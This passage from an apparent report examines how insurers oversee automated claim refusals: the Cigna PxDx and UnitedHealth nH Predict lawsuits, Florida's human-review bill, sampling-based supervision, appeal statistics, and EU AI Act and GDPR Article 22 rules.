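How insurers present files could strengthen this expectation. Lemonade's claims staff use a program that gives instructions for the next steps and, where possible, shows whether the policy covers the loss and any alerts about suspicious activity. BCG's phrase "validating rejections" also suggests the reviewer's job is to confirm a refusal, when it should be to decide whether the insurer owes the money.

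But reviewing every claim could make people even less alert, because they have less reason to keep looking for errors when they rarely find them. The software is wrong on 29 of the 1,000 claims, so someone reviewing them all would find about one mistake in every 34 files. Someone reviewing only the 59 proposed refusals would find a mistake in about one of every three.

The insurer could also change what reviewers expect by adding 59 randomly chosen approved claims to the queue. About 77 of the 118 files would then deserve payment. The extra reviews would cost AUD 885 and could double as the random check for fraud. The insurer could pay those 59 customers immediately, so that nobody waited longer as a result. This would work only if the insurer hid both the payment and the software's recommendation from reviewers, and they decided each claim from the original documents.

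## The view that a human signature is worth little without independent review

Some critics want reviewers to decide every refusal from the original documents, whatever the software recommends. They argue that a person who approves a proposed refusal without opening the file has signed the decision without judging the claim. The signature may even leave the claimant worse off, because the insurer can then tell a customer, a regulator or a court that a qualified professional made the decision.

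Most of the critics' evidence comes from American health insurance, where a plan or the law often requires a doctor to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Much of that evidence consists of allegations not yet proven, and some of the software involved was not AI.

### Cigna's batches of refusals

The best-known example is PxDx, a system that the health insurer Cigna adopted more than a decade ago. ProPublica (2023) described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it will pay for them. Software checks every claim for a listed test against the list. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the software proposes a refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

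Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time. At three minutes each, those 121,000 claims would have taken one person about three years.

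Quick signatures changed which claims Cigna refused. A conventional refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor read the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. Once a refusal cost almost nothing, Cigna could stop paying them, and people with small claims lost the protection that the cost of a proper review had given them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

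Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the patients who did appeal. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His case supports the critics, but it also shows the limits of their remedy, since the second doctor gave a reason that cited the patient's records and was still wrong.

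Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to pay routine claims faster, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. It also said only "a small subset" of services go through PxDx, as Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

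In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a refusal. Even by this account, the doctors mainly check the codes the software has just compared. That could catch a matching error, but it would rarely reveal circumstances of the patient that the codes leave out.

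### What the court has decided about PxDx

Cigna customers sued the company in July 2023. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case, in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

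Under the customers' plans, a medical director was to decide questions of medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used the system. The judge rejected the reading that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. The ruling gives the critics strong legal support, but it rests on the wording of the plans and a California statute. The court has not found that Cigna's doctors worked as the plaintiffs say.

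The judge settled only one disputed fact, and he sided with Cigna, finding that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx refusal produces a distinctive letter and that the company had sent no such letter to those three, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' demands for the unpaid benefits themselves, because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. A patient who proves that an insurer used a bad process to refuse a claim must still prove that the insurer owed the money.

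The case is moving slowly. Another plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed a deadline of October 29 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other customers. Cigna had already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

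### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a more sophisticated tool. This predictive model compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing home. UnitedHealth used it for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company. According to an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care in breach of its insurance agreements. They also allege that the company disciplined employees who departed from the model's predictions.

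The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. Posts presenting this as breaking news spread in September 2026, but Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the lawsuit behind it was nearly three years old. The plaintiffs derive the figure from refusals that patients appealed, and say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If the company refused 10,000 patients and 20 appealed, 18 successful appeals would show that something had gone wrong in those cases, but little about the other 9,980, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

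UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns the tool, said it is not used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The dispute resembles the one over PxDx because UnitedHealth's plan materials said that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court therefore allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence on whether the insurer kept that promise, according to Chipman and Graham (2026) in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. If clinicians signed the refusals but faced discipline for disagreeing with the model, their signatures would be weak evidence that they made the decisions.

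No court has yet ruled on whether that happened. In March 2026 a magistrate judge fully or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. On September 1 the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their expert witnesses, according to a *Scheduling Order* (2026).

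In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. According to the insurance broker NFP, the report found that AI-based claims software contributed to a surge in refusals among the largest insurers.

The increase is large enough to need an explanation, but the two percentages can't show how much of it came from software. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year for hospitals and nursing homes, and refusal rates can also rise because an insurer tightens its criteria or receives more doubtful requests. The rates also don't show how many refusals were wrong, or how long a clinician spent on each.

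### The Labor Department's case

An insurer needs very little technology to refuse claims in bulk. In 2023 the Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealthcare subsidiary that administers claims for employers' health plans. The department alleged that UMR had refused claims for emergency care based on diagnosis codes alone, and that for a time it had refused all claims for urine drug tests without considering whether any patient needed one.

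In the emergency claims, a code can be the wrong evidence. The usual test is whether a sensible person with those symptoms would have thought it was an emergency. Someone who goes to hospital with chest pain and turns out to have indigestion passes that test, but the final diagnosis code records only the indigestion. A reviewer who checked only that the software had read the code correctly would approve the refusal. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to read what the patient reported on arrival.

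Of these systems, only nH Predict is AI in the usual sense, because it makes predictions from data about past patients. PxDx and UMR's use of codes, as their critics describe them, are fixed rules of the kind that insurers have used for decades. Cigna (2025), in its answer to the lawsuit, denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". None of the cases involves a team of language-model agents like Allianz's. They are evidence of what can happen when an insurer makes it much easier to approve a refusal than to question it, which it can do with any kind of software.

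### Florida's attempt to require independent review

In 2026 Florida came close to writing the critics' view into law. House Bill 527 would have applied to most insurers, including home and motor insurers, as well as to workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organisations. The last version, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), would have let insurers use AI to recommend paying or refusing a claim. But only a "qualified human professional", someone with legal authority to adjust or deny that claim, could have refused it or reduced the payment.

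If AI had helped to process the claim, the professional had to do three things before deciding against the claimant:

- analyse the facts of the claim and the terms of the policy "independently" of any AI system
- review the accuracy of the AI system's output
- determine that the policy did not require the payment, or that the insurer should reduce it.

The insurer had to record the professional's name and title, the date and time of the decision, and the basis for it, including anything the AI had supplied. The claimant would have received contact details and an identifying code instead of the name, along with a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. Insurers also had to explain in their claims manuals how they used AI and complied with the law.

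According to the staff analysis *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), a House committee clarified that the bill required professionals to review only refusals, partial refusals and reductions. An insurer could therefore have let software pay claims, as Lemonade does, while taking much more care over refusals and reductions.

The record would have given regulators a useful check. The bill set no minimum review time, but an examiner who found 50 refusals stamped within the same ten seconds would have known that nobody had analysed 50 policies. The written basis for a decision would have been easier to fake, because a language model can draft a plausible explanation for a professional who has read nothing.

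It is less certain that the bill would have covered a system like PxDx. The version in the staff analysis applied to AI, machine learning and algorithms, and defined an algorithm broadly enough to include a matching list. The last version dropped algorithms but still defined an AI system loosely, as a machine-based system that can generate outputs such as recommendations, so a regulator could have argued that PxDx qualified. Cigna denies that PxDx is even an algorithm, so it would presumably have disagreed.

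### The insurers' objections and the end of the bill

Insurers' most practical objection to rules like this is that independent analysis repeats work the software has already done. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that making doctors review each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more doctors. Policyholders would bear some of that expense. The House staff wrote that insurers might face costs, which the staff could not estimate.

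For small property claims, the cost of careful review looks manageable. In the earlier example of 1,000 food claims, careful reviews of the 159 proposed refusals and reductions cost AUD 2,385, compared with about AUD 80 for 30-second glances, a difference of around AUD 2.30 per claim filed. Health insurers that refuse hundreds of thousands of small claims would face a much larger bill, though part of it would be payouts on claims they could no longer afford to contest.

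Insurers can also object that the law already covers bad refusals. Florida's insurance code sets rules for handling claims, and regulators can fine an insurer or suspend its licence for breaking them, whether a person or a program caused the problem. The bill would have required a qualified person to decide every refusal, but it required independent analysis only where AI had assisted. An adjuster who carelessly refused a claim without using any software would not have breached that second requirement. An insurer might then have avoided a tool that makes its adjusters more accurate. Requiring the same analysis for every refusal would solve that problem but cost more.

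The bill also did not define "independently". The word could mean that the professional must reach a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, or only that they must think for themselves after reading it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that the order could matter, and an insurer would want to know which meaning a regulator would enforce.

The bill won its first committee vote 18 to 0, and the House passed it on March 5, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, a legislative tracker. Florida Senate records show that it then went to the Senate Rules Committee and died there on March 13. A companion bill died the same day in the Senate's banking and insurance committee. The Senate's history lists no committee vote on the companion bill after its referral in November 2025. The official entries give no reason for either failure, so it is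 unclear from them whether the insurers' arguments persuaded senators or the bills ran out of time.

### Whether an audit agent's summary would have been enough

Suppose Florida had passed the bill and a system like Nemo proposed to pay Laura AUD 180 of the AUD 250 she claimed for spoiled food. A claims professional who read only the audit agent's summary and approved the reduction would have broken the law. Their analysis could not have been independent of AI, because everything they knew about the facts and the policy would have come from an AI system.

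Reading the summary would not have satisfied the duty to check the AI's output either. If the coverage agent misread a limit in Laura's policy and the audit agent repeated the mistake, the summary would look consistent, and the professional would have to open the policy to find the error. The trace, an automatic record of what each agent received and did, could show where the AUD 180 came from but not whether the policy supports it.

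A lawful review would have started with Laura's claim form, her list of food and the policy. The professional would have worked out what the insurer owed and then compared the result with the agents' finding. For a claim this small, that might take ten minutes. The summary could still help by pointing to the clause or item in dispute, as long as the professional read the clause and didn't rely on the agent's description.

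Cases where software had prepared the evidence would have been harder to judge. It may have translated a document, turned a photograph of a receipt into text, or picked 12 relevant pages out of 400. A professional who reads only those 12 pages is using original evidence, but AI selected it. The professional can read everything in a claim for a fridge of food, but nobody can read the thousands of documents in a large commercial loss, so a strict interpretation of "independently" might be impossible to follow.

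If the agents had proposed to pay Laura in full, the Florida bill would have required no human review, and an insurer could have used the summary however it liked. Nemo's published rule that a professional decides every payout therefore covers more decisions than the bill, but it requires much less of the professional. Allianz has not said whether its reviewers open the original documents before they reduce or refuse a claim.

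### Who takes the blame

A quick approval can also be unfair to the person who gives it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This can protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to manage a situation that years of automation had poorly prepared them for.

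A claims reviewer can end up in a similar position. Cigna's managers chose the PxDx list and set up batch signing, and the company sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases each had handled. The doctors' names were on the refusal letters, though, and ProPublica published several of them. The doctors shared some of the blame, since they could have objected or asked to see the files. But a doctor who refused to sign in batches could not have changed the list, and would presumably have looked slow on the scorecard.

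Allianz's rule that the claims professional bears ultimate responsibility carries the same risk. Holding Nemo's reviewers responsible is fair if they have time to read the documents and can overrule the agents without penalty. But a reviewer who has 30 seconds and a summary that omits the weather agent's mistake has less control over the outcome than the person who designed the process.

Florida's bill dealt with part of this problem. It made the professional responsible for analysing each claim but directed penalties at the insurer. For workers' compensation carriers, fines were up to $2,500 for each accidental violation and $20,000 for each wilful one, with caps of $10,000 and $100,000 for violations arising from the same action. Replacing the name in the letter with a code would have shielded the professional from an angry claimant while still letting a regulator identify who had decided.

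The bill would not have stopped an insurer from setting a target of 100 refusals an hour and then firing the adjuster whose careless refusal was discovered. To prevent that, regulators would need to examine workloads and targets as well as individual files. Reviewers would also need a way to suspend a faulty rule or agent, because someone who can only correct claims one at a time will keep seeing the same mistake and may eventually miss it.

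## The view that people should supervise the system and not each claim

Staff who approve claims one at a time can't fix the software that keeps getting them wrong. Supporters of system-level supervision would have staff stop approving individual claims and instead test the software before launch, re-examine samples of its decisions, watch for unusual patterns and handle appeals. In the purest version, software both pays and refuses claims, and a person decides a claim only if the customer objects.

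Reviewers also have limited time. Looking at 5,000 food claims for 30 seconds each would take them about 42 hours. In the same time, they could examine 250 randomly chosen claims for ten minutes each, which is long enough to read the policy and the customer's list of food.

Some faults also can't be seen in a single file. Suppose software wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims from customers who write in English and 4% from customers whose documents it has to translate. Each refusal might look reasonable, and reviewers would find the bias only by comparing the two groups. Drift, a loss of accuracy over time, can likewise be detected only by comparing many claims. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person can correct one output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study combined results and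 retrain or redesign the system.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known academic argument for this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions, and concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

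Green also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, he says, they should improve it or stop using it. Requiring a human signature lets them avoid that choice and moves the blame to front-line staff.

He still wants algorithms to be supervised. Under his alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency must write a report that justifies using an algorithm for a decision and gives evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public then reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm until the report is approved. After launch, the agency keeps monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

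Green argues that how much to automate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A flight delay claim with a fixed payment needs almost no discretion, so a well-tested program could decide it, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. The leaking dishwasher hose claim calls for judgement about the cause, so Green would by default have a person decide it, even with a good algorithm, until research showed that the algorithm helped.

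Green wrote about governments, although he says much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A private insurer has no public approval process, and the nearest substitute is a regulator that can demand the evidence. An insurer that cited Green to justify removing its reviewers, but published no test results, would be following only the part of his argument that suits it.

Later writers have mostly built on his criticism without giving up individual review. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that when a regulation exempts systems in which a person plays a role, companies have an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what that person does. Gaube and colleagues keep real-time oversight as one of several layers.

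### Support from supervisors and insurers

In its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), EIOPA asks insurers to do much of what system-level supervision involves, in proportion to the risk: regularly monitor the outcomes of their AI systems, audit the systems where appropriate, use performance measures that reveal drift, and give customers a way to complain. EIOPA also expects human oversight, so it doesn't endorse leaving every refusal to software.

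Allianz already relies on this kind of supervision for the half of its German pet insurance claims that no person decides. Insurers have a commercial interest in the approach because it saves them the cost of reviewing each claim, and consultancies and software companies have one because they sell automation. Unless these companies publish error rates, their support for the approach is advocacy rather than evidence that it works.

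Outside insurance, almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected people to move towards supervising the system. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. An insurer could do the same, but its confidence would have to come from testing rather than a low override rate.

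### The tools of supervision

The simplest method is to compare the software's decisions with each claim's final outcome, as Allianz's dashboards do for food claims. This works when new evidence arrives, such as a successful appeal or a repairer's discovery of hidden damage. But if a customer with a valid claim gives up after a refusal, the refusal becomes the final outcome, and the comparison counts the software's decision as correct.

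A professional who re-reviews a random sample of claims without seeing the software's recommendation or decision can catch that mistake. A disagreement doesn't always mean there was an error, so the insurer can have a second professional decide some of the same claims. If the two professionals disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the software, the claims may be hard to judge.

Insurers can also set thresholds that stop automation. In the earlier example of 1,000 food claims, the software proposed to refuse 59. At that rate, a suburb with 40 claims would have two or three refusals on average, and chance alone would produce eight or more in about one such suburb in 500. An insurer could program an approval gate so that once a suburb reached eight refusals, any further ones were held until a person had investigated.

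The alarm might be false, because a group of fraudsters could also cause a cluster of refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. A false alarm does little harm if staff can check the held claims quickly. But after a big storm, several alarms may go off when the claims team is busiest, so the insurer needs spare reviewers.

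Finally, an insurer can break down refusals, complaints and appeals by group. Overall refusal rates are easy to compare but can mislead, since customers in one region may hold policies with more exclusions. A better comparison is the share of valid claims refused in each group, which resembles one of the fairness measures in an annex to EIOPA's opinion. The insurer must first re-review claims to find out which were valid. In the translation example, it would need about 1,140 valid claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 2% and 4% with a standard statistical test.

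Britain's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), already uses complaint rates in this way. In its *General insurance value measures data 2025*, complaints amounted to 7–13% of home insurance claims, 5–6% of travel claims and 0–6% of claims for most other products. The FCA pays closer attention to firms with repeated outlying results.

Claims acceptance rates depend on what firms count. Which?'s *Home and travel claims* reports that Lloyds accepted 45–50% of claims on its buildings-only policies, according to FCA data. Lloyds says it accepts about four in five if enquiries that never became formal claims are excluded. Motor insurers accepted 99% of claims, but that figure can include claims that were underpaid, such as those for written-off cars.

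### How many files to check

If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that all 299 files in a random sample are correct is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A sample of that size therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but rarer errors need much larger samples.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Random files needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
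| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same reasoning applies to a sample with no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a run of operations without a complication doesn't prove the risk is zero. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 divided by *n*. After finding no errors in 300 files, an insurer could reasonably conclude that its error rate was probably below about 1%. For 100,000 claims a year, that could still mean hundreds of mistakes.

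These calculations assume that the re-reviewer recognises every error. If they notice only half, the insurer needs 598 files to have the same chance of finding at least one error when the error rate is 1%. Measuring the error rate is harder than detecting that errors exist. Three errors in 300 files are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so an insurer that finds three errors one month and six the next can't be sure that the software got worse.

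Errors can also cluster. If an insurer handles 100,000 claims in a year and a faulty weather record causes it to refuse 100 valid claims from one suburb, a random sample of 300 of the year's claims has only a 26% chance of including any of them. Checking 20 refusals from each suburb after a storm would almost certainly reveal the fault.

Sampling from the proposed refusals helps reviewers find wrongful ones, even when errors are spread out. In the earlier example, 19 of the 1,000 customers had valid claims that the software proposed to refuse. A random sample of 30 files from all 1,000 would probably include none of these claims, while a random sample of 30 from the 59 proposed refusals would include about ten.

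### A sample from the Los Angeles fires

Regulators have long checked samples of claims decided by people. The California Department of Insurance's *Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination of the Claims Practices* (2026) describes how examiners checked State Farm General's handling of claims from the January 2025 wildfires. They randomly chose 70 closed claims, 70 open claims, 70 smoke and ash claims, and 10 of the 87 claims whose customers had complained directly to the company. A simple random sample of the same size would probably have included only one or two of those 87 claims.

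The examiners alleged 398 violations in 114 of the 220 files, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California cracks down on State Farm* (2026). These included 79 missing or late letters about delays, 41 payments that didn't name the right people and 20 unreasonably low settlement offers. State Farm described many of them as unintentional, "file-specific" errors. A missing letter would look like an oversight in any one file, but the examiners could see from the sample how often it happened. The company agreed with many of the individual findings but denied having a general practice of mishandling claims, according to the Washington Examiner's *State Farm rejects California's allegations of mishandling Los Angeles wildfire claims* (2026).

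The case also shows that this kind of supervision can be slow. The department adopted the report 16 months after the fires. The examination had recovered $41,914.90, but the department believed the problems might affect thousands of survivors.

### People who never appeal

Appeals are supposed to correct the individual mistakes that samples miss, but few people use them. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers health plans sold on the US government's insurance website. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or about one in 320. Insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of the appeals.

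Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage. Insurers there fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024, and 11.5% of the refusals led to an appeal, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least in part.

As with the alleged 90% error rate of nH Predict, this figure can't be applied to the refusals that nobody appealed. Some appeals may also succeed only because they supply a document that was missing the first time. Successful appeals amount to about 9% of all refusals. About 3.6 million refusals were never appealed, and if even one in ten of those was wrong, that would be about 360,000 mistakes, nearly as many as the appeals corrected.

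KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures, covering the largest insurers in 2025. These insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the plans on the government website. The Medicare Advantage figure isn't directly comparable with the previous year's because it covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests.

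A high reversal rate can be a sign of better supervision. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the insurer to review appeals more carefully. The other two markets have no automatic outside medical review.

In Britain, complaints about property and travel claims also appear to succeed often. Which? says insurers upheld more than half of the complaints they received in the second half of 2025. Between April and June 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears disputes that insurers haven't resolved, sided with the customer in 33% of buildings insurance complaints and 32% of travel complaints.

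Low appeal rates are weak evidence that a group is being treated well. In a 2023 KFF survey, 58% of people with Medicare knew they had a right to an outside appeal, compared with 45% of those with Medicaid and 34% of those with plans from the government website. If software refused valid claims equally often in all three groups, the best-informed group might appeal most and appear the worst treated. Green makes a related objection to rights of review on request, because people who have already been harmed must find out about the process and use it.

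### Combining supervision with individual review

Sampling can help customers outside the sample when the same mistake affects many claims. If the weather agent used a faulty record, one sampled refusal can expose the problem. The insurer can then search the traces for every claim that relied on the record and pay the customers it wrongly refused. But if the software misread one customer's handwritten receipt, finding errors in other files won't help that customer, who needs someone to look at their own claim before the refusal or on appeal.

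An insurer can have people supervise the system and also review some claims individually. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends supervising the system in general but requiring a person to approve decisions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. For small claims, an insurer could also require a person to approve every proposed refusal or reduction, and have people check a sample of the rest.

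Suppose an insurer receives 30,000 food claims a year, in the same proportions as the earlier example. At AUD 15 per review, checking all 4,770 proposed refusals and reductions would cost AUD 71,550. Reviewing a random sample of 300 full payments would add AUD 4,500 and probably reveal three or four invalid claims. Reviewing all 25,230 full payments would cost AUD 378,450.

The insurer should also re-review a random sample of the refusals that its reviewers confirm, including those that nobody appeals. The results would let it estimate how many wrongful refusals get past both the software and the reviewer.

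## What European, British and Australian law requires

No general rule in the European Union, Britain or Australia requires a person to decide every claim. EU and British data protection laws come closest, because they restrict some decisions that software makes alone and usually entitle the customer to ask for human intervention afterwards. Australian law sets standards for handling claims but mostly lets insurers choose whether a person or software decides them.

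### The EU's AI Act and EIOPA's opinion

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individual customers in life and health insurance, as EIOPA explains in its opinion of August 2025. A system that decides whether a home policy covers a burst hose is therefore not high-risk. The entry also leaves out claims under private health policies, although a refused treatment can harm a customer more than a higher premium. An amendment that Digital Policy Alert lists as in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

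The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and it requires the companies using these systems to assign competent staff to do this. It doesn't require a person to approve each result, so an insurer could meet both duties by supervising the system as a whole.

EIOPA's opinion explains how older insurance laws, which require insurers to govern their business soundly and treat customers fairly, apply to AI outside the high-risk list. EIOPA addressed the opinion to national supervisors, and EIOPA (2025) stressed when announcing it that it sets no new requirements. A supervisor couldn't penalise an insurer simply for departing from the opinion, but could use it to judge whether the insurer had met its existing duties.

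EIOPA expects an insurer to assess how much harm a system could do and then choose controls to match. The assessment should consider how many customers the system affects, whether any are vulnerable, and how far the system can act on its own. A tool that sorts invoices would need little oversight. One that refuses claims from thousands of storm victims would need much more, but EIOPA doesn't say that a person must decide each claim.

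The opinion comes closest to recommending individual review when it discusses AI that processes text or images. Because nobody can fully explain how these systems reach a particular output, EIOPA suggests that insurers may compensate with measures such as better data controls or human oversight. This applies to teams of language-model agents, but insurers can choose between the measures or combine them.

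Insurers should also train the staff who oversee AI and keep records of the data and methods behind each system. These records help an examiner reconstruct how a model was built and tested, but they don't necessarily show what each agent did on a particular claim. The examiner would need the trace for that. If a customer asks, the insurer should explain plainly how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them.

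An insurer remains responsible for an AI system even if another company built it. It may outsource some of the oversight work but is still responsible for that work. Two years after the opinion's publication, which would be August 2027, EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors are applying it.

### When EU data protection law restricts automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It protects only individuals, so a company claiming for a damaged warehouse can't rely on it.

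The EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. When all three are met, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits the decision unless an exception allows it, whether or not the customer has objected.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and this is the condition most relevant to an audit agent. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an insurer can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click a button, even though a literal reading of the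 Irish description would allow it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Whether refusing a claim has a significant enough effect depends partly on the amount. Refusing to pay for a family's ruined kitchen floor would very probably qualify, because it concerns their rights under a contract and could cost them thousands of euros. Refusing a €150 claim for spoiled food would do much less harm. The claimant could still argue that the refusal has a legal effect, since Article 22 sets no minimum amount, but the insurer could reply that a mistaken refusal leaves the claimant's right to payment intact.

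Article 22 also makes no distinction between decisions for and against the customer. Software that pays a claim in full has still made a decision, although the customer then has little reason to complain.

### The exceptions and the right to a person

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
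- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent.

An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Software could therefore refuse the kitchen floor claim without a person seeing it, but only if the exception applied and a person reconsidered the claim if the family asked.

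Lawyers can disagree about when automation is "necessary" to perform an insurance contract. Insurers managed for decades with human adjusters, which suggests that it isn't, but after a storm produces 5,000 claims in a weekend, an insurer could argue that it can't decide them promptly any other way. If an insurer relies on consent instead, customers must be able to give it freely. An insurer that leaves claims undecided unless customers accept automation would struggle to show that they had a real choice.

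The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data. An insurer may base a solely automated decision on such information only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must provide suitable safeguards in either case. This rule covers a travel claim supported by a hospital report, but generally not a pet claim supported by a vet's invoice, because the invoice describes an animal's health.

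Insurers must also tell customers that they make automated decisions of this kind, and give them meaningful information about the logic behind the decisions and their likely consequences. These duties can matter as much as the right to human intervention, since a customer who doesn't know why software refused a claim will find it hard to contest the refusal.

### When a score is itself the decision

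The SCHUFA case concerned a woman, identified as OQ, whose loan application failed after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a "determining role", so producing it was itself an automated decision under Article 22, even though another company made the final choice.

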